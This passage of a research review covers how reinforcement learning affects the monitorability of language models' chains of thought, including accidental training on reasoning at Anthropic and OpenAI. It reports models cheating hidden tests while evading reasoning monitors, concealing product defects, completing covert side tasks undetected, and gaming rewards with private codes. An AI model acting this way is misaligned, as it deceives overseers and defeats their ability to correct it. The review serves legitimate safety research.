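Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether an outsider could get the answer from the chain of thought. A program deletes the answer from the reasoning. GPT-4o-mini then answers twice, once from the question and the reasoning and once from the reasoning alone. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass it with steps missing, so a low score is stronger evidence than a high one.

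The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that programs can grade. Training generally raised accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, meaning the model's answer was largely fixed before it began to reason.

The change depended on the task. In geometry problems, the trained model wrote out slopes, line equations and intersections, which both the model and an outside reader could use. In a task that required a series of matrix operations, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan or a partial restatement of the instructions. The model had apparently learned to get more answers right without writing out the operations.

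To check whether reasoning improved accuracy, Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the model that reasoned finished 5 percentage points less accurate, on average, than the one that answered immediately. On the remaining tasks, it finished 18 points more accurate. This is good evidence that the scores were low because the model didn't need the reasoning, and that they aren't just an artifact of cutting off the text.

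When accuracy rose, the model's answers did not reliably depend more on its reasoning. The gain in accuracy had a correlation of 0.17 with the change in CIR, which could easily be chance. Its correlation with the change in SR was stronger, at 0.57, but both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On tasks with smaller gains, SR usually fell.

Tasks that began with a high SR tended to end with one (a correlation of 0.62), and CIR followed the same pattern more weakly (0.40). This is what one would expect if a masked reward leaves the style of reasoning mostly unchanged and selects among the kinds of reasoning the model already produces.

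Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. For eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, they first trained the model on worked reasoning from a stronger model, o3-mini, without the final answers. Reinforcement learning then proceeded as before, with a reward for the answer alone. The approximate results at the end were:

| Worked examples | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
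| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved, from about 30% with no examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. This remedy can be used even when the chain of thought is completely hidden from the reward model. The examples gave the model a way of reasoning that helped with the task, and the reward for correct answers then preserved it. SR rose during reinforcement learning, whereas it had collapsed without the examples.

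The other remedy added CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer. Either one improved both measures without lowering accuracy, but it removes the mask by making the reward depend on the chain of thought. It also gives the model an incentive to game the measure, for instance by copying the question into its reasoning so that GPT-4o-mini doesn't need to be shown it. The researchers checked for this with a stricter version of SR that also removes paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a similar reward for reasoning that is informative about the model's own output, which made the reasoning of three deliberately degraded models easier to monitor.

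These results come from models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters that had not learned to reason at length, and many of the tasks were puzzles that a model can learn to answer directly. A large model may not be able to answer a hard problem that way. Still, the experiment shows that rewarding correct answers does not automatically keep the reasoning relevant.

### When reasoning spreads on its own

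Zhu and colleagues found the opposite. Their models learned to reason at length after an empty think block, with a reward that depended only on the final boxed answer. The models may have learned something new, or they may have gone back to the reasoning they already did in thinking mode.

The researchers first measured how much the new responses resembled thinking-mode text. They compared the probability the original model assigned to each response after an open think block with the probability it assigned after an empty one. By this measure, the trained 8-billion-parameter model's responses were more like thinking-mode text than the original model's non-thinking responses in 94% of comparisons. The figures for the 4- and 1.7-billion-parameter models were 86% and 84%. The models' internal activations (the numbers passed between their layers) also shifted toward thinking mode. In the largest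 model, this shift was 56% of the distance between the two modes.

Resemblance doesn't show that the thinking caused the gain in accuracy, so the researchers intervened on the activations. At each layer of the largest model, they identified the eight directions that best separated thinking from non-thinking mode. While the trained model wrote its answers, they reset only its activations along those directions to the values the original model would have had. They also tried the reverse, giving the original model the trained model's values.

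Each version answered 90 AIME problems twice, so the shares in the paper correspond to the following numbers of correct answers out of 180.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 34 |
| Trained | 74 |
| Trained, with the original's thinking directions | 44 |
| Original, with the trained model's thinking directions | 54 |

Resetting the eight directions removed 30 of the 40 extra correct answers, or 75% of the gain. Transferring them to the original model produced half of the gain. Doing the same with eight random directions had little effect. Resetting the eight directions along which activations varied most removed 22% of the gain, and transferring them produced 25%, so some of the effect may not be specific to thinking. The percentages are rough because there were so few problems.

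A few of the original model's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, attend to the empty think block and keep the model in non-thinking mode. When the researchers blocked this attention in the 5% of heads where it was strongest, the activations of the original 8-billion-parameter model moved 78% of the way to thinking mode, compared with 3% when they did the same to a random 5%. Reinforcement learning acted on some of the same heads, and copying the output of a single one from the trained model into the original produced 44% of the full shift.

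Nothing in the reward referred to thinking, but correct responses scored 2 to 6 percentage points higher than wrong ones in the same group on the researchers' measure of how much a response resembled thinking. To test whether this difference could change the model, the researchers took a single training step from the original version, which moved the activations slightly toward thinking mode. When they shuffled the advantages within each group, so that they no longer depended on correctness, the step moved the activations slightly away from it.

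Qwen3-8B solves 74% of these AIME problems in thinking mode and less than 20% without it. Written reasoning therefore raises V a great deal, so the gradient favors it even when the template has just told the model not to think. In Yu and colleagues' matrix task, the written steps made little difference to the answer, and the model stopped writing them. The same kind of reward produced both results, which differed because reasoning helped much more on the AIME problems.

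This is somewhat reassuring for the hardest tasks. As long as a model can't solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, a masked reward will keep the steps that matter in the text, in some form the model can use. This becomes less reassuring as models learn to do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

### Changes that begin outside the grader

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warned that the ability to oversee models by reading their reasoning may be fragile, and urged developers to consider how their training decisions affect it. Masking the reasoning from the grader addresses only one such decision. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines several others, including pretraining, model architecture, reinforcement learning and the use of text written by other models. Most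 of these could change the reasoning even if no grader read it.

The study uses two proxies for monitorability. No-CoT capability is how well a model can solve problems without writing a chain of thought. The higher it is, the more thinking the model can do unseen. CoT controllability is how well a model can control what it writes in its chain of thought, such as by avoiding a particular word when told to. A model with more of this control would be better able to keep signs of misbehavior out of its reasoning, if it had a reason to.

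A model may be able to solve a problem silently or censor its reasoning and still do neither, so these abilities don't show what it will actually do. OpenAI calls them imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

#### Control over the reasoning

In March 2026, reasoning models seemed to have reassuringly little control over their chains of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes a test of more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters or adding a given word to every sentence. Thirteen reasoning models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Many of them noted in their reasoning that they were breaking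 the instruction but kept breaking it.

*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports that models follow instructions better in their responses than in their chains of thought. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time with instructions such as to reason about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome".

This fits a masked reward, which gives a model no credit for following an instruction about its reasoning unless doing so improves the response. Following an instruction to avoid a useful word could easily make the response worse. Consistent with this, controllability fell more than tenfold while a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model was trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. It also fell when models reasoned for longer. Larger models had somewhat more control than smaller ones, although the difference tapered off.

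In a discussion of *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, a summary by Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, one of the researchers offered two guesses about why newer Claude models have less control over their reasoning than older ones. The newer models may have had more reinforcement learning on checkable answers, or the older ones may have had training that acted directly on their chains of thought.

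The low scores may partly reflect a lack of practice. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reports that fine-tuning models on instructions about their reasoning from a different test raised their scores on OpenAI's test by an average of 5.9 percentage points. Without the one type of instruction that was very similar in both tests, the gain was still 5.0 points, which is large for models that started at 15.4% or less. OpenAI tried to increase models' control over their reasoning with better prompts, but this transferred poorly to new types of instruction. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their control slightly.

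By November 2026, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, as can training on text written by other models. The OLMo result from March, which seems to contradict this, came from one small model trained only on mathematics. Reinforcement learning on many kinds of tasks, including some with detailed instructions, might teach a model to follow instructions in its reasoning as well. That would be another case of training on the response changing the chain of thought. OpenAI's summary doesn't show whether this is the cause, or rule out that some training has the opposite effect. For now, whether reinforcement learning raises or lowers controllability appears to depend on what the training contains.

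#### Reasoning without a chain of thought

The evidence on no-CoT capability is clearer. OpenAI found that this capability improves as a base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Lowering perplexity is the main aim of pretraining, which happens before any grader or format reward is used.

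draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence of a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without a chain of thought. The post asks every leading developer to publish the relationship between the two, as OpenAI has done. A correlation across models can't show that perplexity itself is the cause, because later base models also tend to be larger and to have newer designs. But it would be surprising if a model that predicts text better did not also get better at working out, within a single prediction, what a written calculation would have told it.

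Some architectural changes add to the effect. A looped transformer, for example, passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes the next token, so it can do more computation for each word that a monitor can read. The post cites a report that GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, has this design.

How well a model can answer without a chain of thought also affects which reasoning a masked reward selects for. In Hanna and Corrado's addition test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could rarely add five four-digit numbers without writing running totals. For that model, the totals raise V greatly, so training would preserve them. A model that could add the numbers without writing the totals would get the same reward either way, so training would no longer favor keeping them. Better pretraining can therefore make the written reasoning less complete even if the reward, format and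 mask stay the same.

#### Signs of a decline

Until recently, the direct measurements were fairly encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not meaningfully reduce monitorability, and that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. The title of *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) goes further, describing reinforcement learning on checkable answers as spontaneously aligning a model's reasoning. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that any such benefit depends heavily on the task.

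The newest models look harder to monitor than earlier ones. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from September 2026, quotes OpenAI's report on Astra, which found that the model's chain of thought contained less incriminating information about its misbehavior than those of earlier models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

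OpenAI has committed to not directly optimizing the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models, so deliberate grading of the reasoning is unlikely to explain Astra's decline. The lifecycle study offers several other explanations, but comparing one released model with the next can't show which are responsible, because the pretraining, architecture and reinforcement learning may all have changed at once.

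## What happens when the reasoning itself is rewarded or penalised?

A format reward depends only on the tags around the chain of thought. Some developers also reward the text between the tags, often to keep it in one language.

### Keeping the reasoning in one language

DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to the base model, which was trained on text in several languages, especially those two. R1-Zero's reward did not discourage mixing, since a correct answer received the same reward whatever language the reasoning was in.

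For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a language consistency reward:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the chain of thought in the target language}}{\text{all words of the chain of thought}}$$

If the target language is English and a chain of thought has 170 English words and 30 Chinese ones, the language reward is 170/200 = 0.85. DeepSeek added this directly to the other rewards, so if a correct answer is worth 1 point, the output gets 1.85 when it is right and 0.85 when it is wrong (ignoring format). Using the Chinese words lowers the language reward by 0.15 compared with writing only in English, so it increases the expected total reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 15 percentage points.

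As with small format rewards, though, the penalty's small size stops mattering when every answer in a group is correct. Rewards of 2, 2, 1.85 and 1.85 give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so training strongly discourages even a little language mixing on questions the model already answers correctly. A model could also raise its score with filler. Adding 100 English words to the example would raise the share from 0.85 to 270/300 = 0.90.

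DeepSeek tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter distilled model. Language consistency in the reasoning stayed stable during training with the reward but declined steadily without it. With the reward, the model performed about as well on mathematics and slightly worse on coding, though DeepSeek plots these results without giving exact figures. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read. It also filtered out mixed-language reasoning, long paragraphs and code blocks when it collected about 600,000 reasoning examples for a later round of training.

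In *Magistral*, Mistral translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages and gave a bonus of 0.1 when a classifier found that the problem, reasoning and answer were all in the same language. Mistral reports no loss of performance on reasoning tasks, and the model could also reason in languages outside the translated set.

Other experiments found a larger drop in accuracy. In *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025), several ways of keeping a model's reasoning in Ukrainian, including a reward for the share of Ukrainian words, lowered its accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 70.9% to between 62% and 64%. In *Think Natively* (2025), removing the language reward raised accuracy, but the model then responded to every question in English. The size of the drop probably depends on how well the model reasons in the target language. If it answers more questions correctly when it reasons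 in English than in Ukrainian, a reward for correctness alone will favor English, and a language reward has to counteract that.

How a program measures language also matters. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examines a model that had to pass a yes-or-no language check while a stronger model judged its reasoning. The model being trained often wrote reasoning full of Chinese and English words, with just enough of the target language to pass. A reward based on the share of target-language words would have penalized this, though the model could still raise its score by padding.

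A developer who cares only about what users read can leave the reasoning out of the reward. The language penalty in *Jais 3* (2026), on an Arabic-centered model, covers only the text after the closing reasoning tag. It grows with the fraction of letters in the wrong script, and the developers waive it for code. This keeps the reasoning hidden from the reward, but the model may reason in a language that its users can't read.

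Rewarding language consistency is fairly harmless compared with rewarding the content of the reasoning. A plan to cheat written in fluent English still earns the full consistency reward, so this reward gives the model no reason to hide the plan.

### Rewarding harmless reasoning

In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek assigned each general request to either a helpfulness set or a safety set, each with its own reward model. Only the safety model evaluated the reasoning, because DeepSeek wanted to catch risks, biases and harmful content anywhere in the output.

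Suppose a user asks how to make a poisonous gas, and the model works out a recipe in its chain of thought but then refuses to give it. A grader that reads only the refusal would find nothing wrong, but anyone who can read the reasoning has the recipe. A developer therefore has good reason to check the reasoning for harm when users can see it, as they can with R1.

The difficulty arises when harm is visible only in the reasoning. The table shows how an otherwise accurate safety grader would label four invented outputs.

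| Reasoning | Response | Grader reads the response | Grader reads both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the recipe | Refuses | Safe | Unsafe |
| Considers the request without the recipe | Refuses | Safe | Safe |
| Plans to slip a hidden flaw into some code | Code with the hidden flaw | Safe | Unsafe |
| Doesn't mention the flaw | Code with the hidden flaw | Safe | Safe |

If the grader reads both the reasoning and the response, the model can increase its reward by moving from the first row to the second, as the developer wants, or from the third row to the fourth, which leaves the harm in place and removes the only evidence of it. A grader that reads only the response doesn't discourage the recipe or the flaw, but it gives the model no reason to conceal them.

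OpenAI describes the chain of thought as a private space where a model can think without punishment. Its policy is not to grade that text, because grading it may teach a model to write acceptable reasoning without behaving acceptably.

Many developers don't disclose enough to show whether they follow a similar policy. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, a survey of models with downloadable weights, found two whose developers explicitly describe training the chain of thought against a reward model: DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M1. MiniMax's reward model favored long reasoning, so its developers had to keep recalibrating it as the model being trained learned to exploit this. The survey could not determine whether the reward models for Qwen3, GLM-4.5, Llama Nemotron and Kimi K2 read the reasoning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a reward model that follows rubrics to evaluate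 "policy trajectories", which may or may not include the chain of thought.

The survey also notes that developers can put pressure on reasoning without any reward, by choosing which examples a model learns to imitate. For example, Qwen's developers removed examples whose reasoning showed guesswork or contradicted the answer. If a filter removes openly dishonest reasoning but misses dishonest responses, the remaining examples will show the model how to be dishonest without mentioning it in its reasoning. The survey leaves open whether R1 and MiniMax-M1 express fewer misaligned thoughts than they would have without this training.

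### Rewarding sound reasoning

Developers can also grade reasoning for its quality. In *SAIL-RL*, Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained models that answer questions about images. They were concerned that rewarding correct answers also reinforces faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

Their judge, a Gemini model, gives the reasoning three scores of 0 or 1: whether the logic holds, whether the claims fit the image, the question and general knowledge, and whether the answer follows from the reasoning. The thinking score T is the average of the three. A further score, J, is 1 if the model correctly decided whether the question needed reasoning at all, and A is 1 if the answer is correct. With F for format, the total is

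$$R = 0.9\,(J \times T \times A) + 0.1\,F$$

Suppose the model made the right decision and kept the format. A correct answer with reasoning that passes all three checks earns 1.0. If the reasoning fails one check, the reward drops to 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 = 0.7. If it fails all three, or if the answer is wrong, the model earns only the 0.1 for format.

Multiplying the scores prevents the model from making up for a wrong answer with reasoning that impresses the judge. If the developers averaged J, T and A instead, a wrong answer with perfect scores for its reasoning would receive a reward of 2/3. Shu and colleagues tested both versions and also trained a model on the answer reward alone.

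| Reward | MathVision | LogicVista |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Average of the scores | 46.1 | 60.7 |
| Product of the scores | 49.4 | 63.8 |

The product did best on both benchmarks. The average did slightly worse than not grading the reasoning, although differences of about a point could be chance. Scores of 0 or 1 worked better than scores on a continuous scale. Shu and colleagues attribute this to the judge being inconsistent about fine distinctions. Replacing Gemini with a much smaller open model lowered performance by only about a point on each benchmark.

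These are gains in accuracy, which the judge's ratings of the reasoning can't inflate. The evidence that the reasoning improved is weaker. During training, the judge's score for consistency between reasoning and answer stayed nearly perfect, while it fell in the model trained only on answers. That decline resembles what Yu and colleagues found with answer-only rewards. But the training directly rewarded a high consistency score, so a high score could reflect better reasoning or merely reasoning that the judge rates highly.

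The product also lets a model that already knows the answer earn the full reward by writing a tidy derivation it didn't use to find that answer. This may do little harm for a geometry question, but in a task where the correctness check is easy to fool, the model could earn the full reward for a bad response with a respectable justification.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

Bakker and Anwar argue that developers should train models to be monitorable, just as they train them to be helpful. Their reward depends on how much the reasoning reveals about the response, not on whether the reasoning looks good, and it requires no labels or monitor.

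The quantity they want to increase is the conditional mutual information between the chain of thought z and the response y, given the prompt x. It measures how much reading z reduces one's uncertainty about y, beyond what x already reveals. To estimate it, they sample n outputs for a prompt, as GRPO does anyway, and use the model itself to calculate how probable each response would be after each of the n chains of thought. Output i gets

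$$r_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1}+p_{i2}+\dots+p_{in})/n}$$

where p_ik is the probability of response i after chain of thought k, and |y_i| is the number of tokens in response i. The reward is high if the response is much more probable after its own reasoning than after the average reasoning in the group.

Suppose the model writes four programs for the same task, and one of them cheats by recognising the test cases. For simplicity, treat each program as a single token. If the cheating program's reasoning states the plan to cheat, that program might have a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other three chains of thought. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the reasoning conceals the plan and the program is equally probable after all four chains of thought, the reward is log 1 = 0. An honest program with equally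 revealing reasoning would also earn 1.1, so the model gains nothing by making a dishonest plan look honest.

Bakker and Anwar cap the rewards in each group at the 75th percentile, so that training concentrates on the less informative reasoning. They also limit how far the responses to a given chain of thought can drift from the original model's. Without that limit, a model could raise its score with a private code, such as opening with "Okay" before honest programs and "Right" before dishonest ones. To set up this code, the model would have to change how it responds to the same words, which the limit penalises. With loss masking, the reward for informativeness updates only the chain of thought, and the limit updates only the response.

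#### Repairing three damaged models

Bakker and Anwar first tried the method on models whose reasoning had become less informative through other training. One was a coding model trained to pass visible tests while evading a monitor that read its chain of thought. Another was a customer-support model trained to conceal product defects, using invented documents that also described a monitor that could get it shut down. The table compares these models with versions trained to make their reasoning informative and with a control rewarded only for longer reasoning.

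| | Damaged | Trained to be informative | Rewarded for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% | 64.4% |
| Coding: programs that pass the hidden tests | 11.2% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
| Coding: cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Coding: false alarms | 2.9% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Support: defects denied | 55.6% | 24.5% | 15.8% |
| Support: denials that the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% | 38.8% |

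The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating in the coding test. But the model also cheated less, so the share of all programs that cheated undetected fell from about 85% to 17%. In the support test, undetected denials fell from about 34% of cases to 2%. The length control denied fewer defects mainly because it refused to answer 67% of the time.

The reward reduced cheating even though it did not depend on good behavior. Bakker and Anwar distinguish two ways for reasoning to become more informative. The model can keep its behavior and reveal its plan, or it can switch to reasoning whose result is easier to predict, such as solving the problem properly. To see which had happened, they gave the damaged coding model the trained model's chains of thought. It then passed the hidden tests 47.6% of the time, compared with 12.0% with its own. It could already write correct programs after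 honest reasoning, and the training had mostly made that reasoning more common. With a different starting model, revealing the cheating might have been easier to learn than stopping.

The third model, GPT-OSS-120B, had learned to shorten its reasoning. Another language model rated how complete and readable the reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4. On a set of hard science questions, shortening lowered the score from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. On AIME problems, it recovered only 24% of the loss. Rewarding length did about as well in this test, so the results are weak evidence for the mutual-information reward in particular.

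#### Models without deliberate damage

The method also made the reasoning of an undamaged model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, easier to monitor. A monitor read part of the reasoning and predicted whether the model's response to a harmful request would be safe. Its balanced accuracy, which is 50% for random guessing, rose from 63.8% to 74.6% on one benchmark and by about 5 points on each of two others. The reasoning became shorter, so extra length can't explain the improvement.

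The evidence that reasoning had more influence on answers is less convincing. On questions about everyday ethical disputes, the share of chains of thought in which at least one passage clearly shifted the answer rose from 15% to 18%, and from 24% to 32% when the prompt hinted at an answer. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely in both cases.

A model can game the reward by copying its response into its reasoning, and the trained coding models did this in 35% of their chains of thought. When Bakker and Anwar deleted the copies, the monitor still caught 35.6% of the cheating, compared with 37.4% before. In a separate test, replacing the reasoning with the bare answer scored 102.7 on their measure, compared with 100.1 for the original reasoning, so the reward gives little incentive to drop the reasoning. Keeping the reasoning and adding the answer scored 105.1, which may explain why the models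 sometimes copied their responses.

Without the limit on changes to the response, accuracy on the science questions was 27.4% instead of 46.6%, the average chain of thought was nearly four times as long, and false alarms in the coding test rose to 20.1%.

#### Does this reward escape the objection?

The mutual-information reward avoids the objection as it applies to a safety grader. In the earlier table, the model could get a higher reward by deleting its plan to plant a flaw. Under the mutual-information reward, deleting the plan would normally lower its reward, because the flawed code would become harder to predict. The model also can't get much reward for reasoning that doesn't affect its response, since the reward is zero if the response is equally probable whichever chain of thought precedes it.

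The method has an advantage over masking because it keeps rewarding text that determines what the model does next, whereas a masked reward stops favoring written steps once the model can do without them. The method may therefore counteract some of the drift that occurs when nobody grades the reasoning.

But reasoning can be informative about a response without being honest about it. Mutual information doesn't depend on meaning, so reasoning that always stated the opposite of what the model then did would score as well as candid reasoning. The limit discourages a model from inventing such a code, but would not remove one it already had. The reward also covers only what the model does, not why. If a model flatters a user to win approval, its reasoning can earn the full reward by outlining the flattering reply without mentioning the motive. And if the model cheats in the same way every time,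 admitting this in its reasoning adds no mutual information, so the reward can't encourage it to do so.

Bakker and Anwar acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning. On the science questions, they found no meaningful increase in control over the chain of thought after accounting for length. They leave open how well the gains would survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion. A later round of ordinary reinforcement learning would again reward only the response, and could remove whatever helps a monitor without improving the answer.

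## What happened when graders saw the reasoning by mistake?

Developers who mean to hide the chain of thought from graders can still expose it by accident. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has disclosed several such cases since 2025. OpenAI disclosed one in May 2026.

### Exposures at Anthropic

In the first case, Anthropic (2025) disclosed in a report on whether Claude Opus 4 might carry out sabotage that its training had put some pressure on the reasoning of Opus 4 and an earlier model, Sonnet 3.7. This had probably discouraged both models from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. Anthropic had no strict policy against such pressure, and its staff had miscommunicated about it. They realized this only when METR, which was reviewing the report, asked about it. Anthropic moved away from the practice with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added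 a paragraph to the system card (a public account of a model's training and tests) for Opus 4.5, clarifying that it was still not training on the chain of thought.

The later cases were technical errors. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes one that let the reward depend on the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes (complete attempts at a task). In all of these episodes, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. A disproportionate number of the episodes came late in training.

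That share is small, but an error there could have a larger effect than elsewhere. A grader that scores answers to questions about misuse is probably looking for harmful content, so it is more likely than most graders to react to a harmful thought. When the exposure comes near the end of training, little training remains that might reverse its effects.

In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to selected partners, Anthropic disclosed a much larger error. The code that computes rewards had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected only three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of STEM problems. It had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7 had the same problem in 7.8% of episodes.

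The reward code had access to the reasoning in 8% of episodes, but the reasoning may have changed the reward in fewer of them. A program that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total, for example, would give the same reward with or without that access. But in some cases the graders with access included preference models (reward models trained on comparisons between responses), and the reasoning could have affected their scores.

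The problem continued in the next generation of models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic estimated in August 2026 that reasoning had leaked into the reward in at least 2.7% of their episodes, according to a news summary on Webull. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August report, lists the exposure among several lapses, including training directly on misaligned behavior. Anthropic aims to bring the share below 0.1% with new controls. That would be a large improvement, but 0.1% is still more than ten times the share in the first Opus 4.6 error.

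### Did the exposure change Claude's reasoning?

Anthropic doesn't know how much the 8% error affected Mythos Preview, but considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's capacity for opaque reasoning (completing a task without legible reasoning about it) and secret-keeping (acting on something without mentioning it). Anthropic tested both abilities, but neither test was designed to isolate the error's effect.

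Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a test for hidden codes in the model's reasoning. Researchers trained two copies of the base model to reason, using 9,000 mathematics transcripts produced during reinforcement learning. One copy was trained on the original reasoning and the other on a different model's paraphrases, which would have erased most information hidden in the choice of words or punctuation. The two copies did about equally well on a mathematics benchmark, so the original reasoning probably contained no useful hidden code.

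This is reassuring about hidden codes, but a grader that penalizes certain thoughts is more likely to train a model to leave them out than to encode them. Paraphrasing can't reveal a thought the model never wrote down. Anthropic similarly notes that a model without a hidden code may still leave out things a monitor needs to know. The test also used only mathematics, while the error mostly affected computer use and office work.

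The evidence on secret-keeping comes mainly from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. In attempts with long chains of thought, earlier models almost never succeeded, while Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. Anthropic calls this a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control its reasoning. But the earlier models included Opus 4.6, which had the same fault in its training, so the comparison can't isolate the fault's effect.

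With thinking turned on, Opus 4.5 mentioned its side task in 74% of attempts, while Opus 4.6 did so in only 26%. According to Anthropic, it did not train on Opus 4.5's chain of thought, so this drop is what one would expect if letting graders see the reasoning had taught Opus 4.6 to mention its side task less. But the models also differed in many other ways. In February, before it had reported the larger error, Anthropic suggested two other reasons why its models don't always mention their side tasks. They had learned from examples of earlier models' reasoning, and they sometimes wrote text resembling reasoning in their responses, which graders do read. Both reasons also apply to Opus 4.5, so they don't easily explain why Opus 4.6 mentioned its side task so much less often.

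Results from the older models suggest that such comparisons support only limited conclusions. Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7 had both been under pressure not to reveal harmful information in their reasoning, but Opus 4 could not avoid mentioning its side task when it was thinking, which made it far easier to catch than Sonnet 3.7.

A reader commenting on Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggested a more direct comparison. Since the 8% error affected only three kinds of task, one could check whether the model controls its reasoning better on those tasks than on software engineering. Models may reason differently about spreadsheets and software anyway, so the cleanest test would be to repeat the training without the error, but that would be very expensive for a model of this size.

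Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview may be better than Opus 4.6 at controlling its reasoning and evading monitors, but is still not good at either. Anthropic has moderate confidence that monitoring will work in most situations, because it believes that when a task requires many steps of reasoning, the model can't benefit from writing them out without making them legible. This doesn't require the model to give a complete account of its reasoning, which Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model does.

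Later models have become better at this kind of control. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its thinking and completing covert side tasks. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### OpenAI's disclosure

The fault at OpenAI affected part of the reinforcement learning for several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. The graders were language models that scored transcripts, and their scores fed into the reward. Some of the transcripts included the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete attempts).

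OpenAI found the fault by building a system that automatically detects training on the chain of thought and applying it to past runs. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, had reviewed the Anthropic incidents weeks earlier and praised OpenAI for apparently preventing this kind of training. Redwood follows these companies closely, so its mistake suggests that outsiders can't tell whether a developer is keeping the chain of thought hidden from graders.

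OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft of its disclosure before publishing it. Redwood then wrote a review, and OpenAI added answers to the most important questions it raised. The disclosure relies on two main tests.

In one test, OpenAI checked whether seeing the reasoning changed the grader's scores. Language models don't grade perfectly consistently, so OpenAI also measured how often two graders agreed when neither could see the reasoning and their prompts differed slightly. A grader that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as those two agreed with each other.

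The other test used an existing set of evaluations to measure how well a monitor could detect behavior from the model's reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the datasets and the code for the metric, called g-mean². The metric multiplies the share of misbehavior the monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the misbehavior and clears 90% of the harmless cases scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

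OpenAI found that the score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score. The repeat is better evidence, because in a before-and-after comparison some other part of training could have offset any damage. OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, so there is only a before-and-after comparison for that model.

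OpenAI also deliberately let graders read the reasoning in experiments, to see how much of this training it takes to change a chain of thought. Various amounts did not change the properties the researchers measured. All but one of the experiments exposed more samples to graders than the training of any of the released models did.

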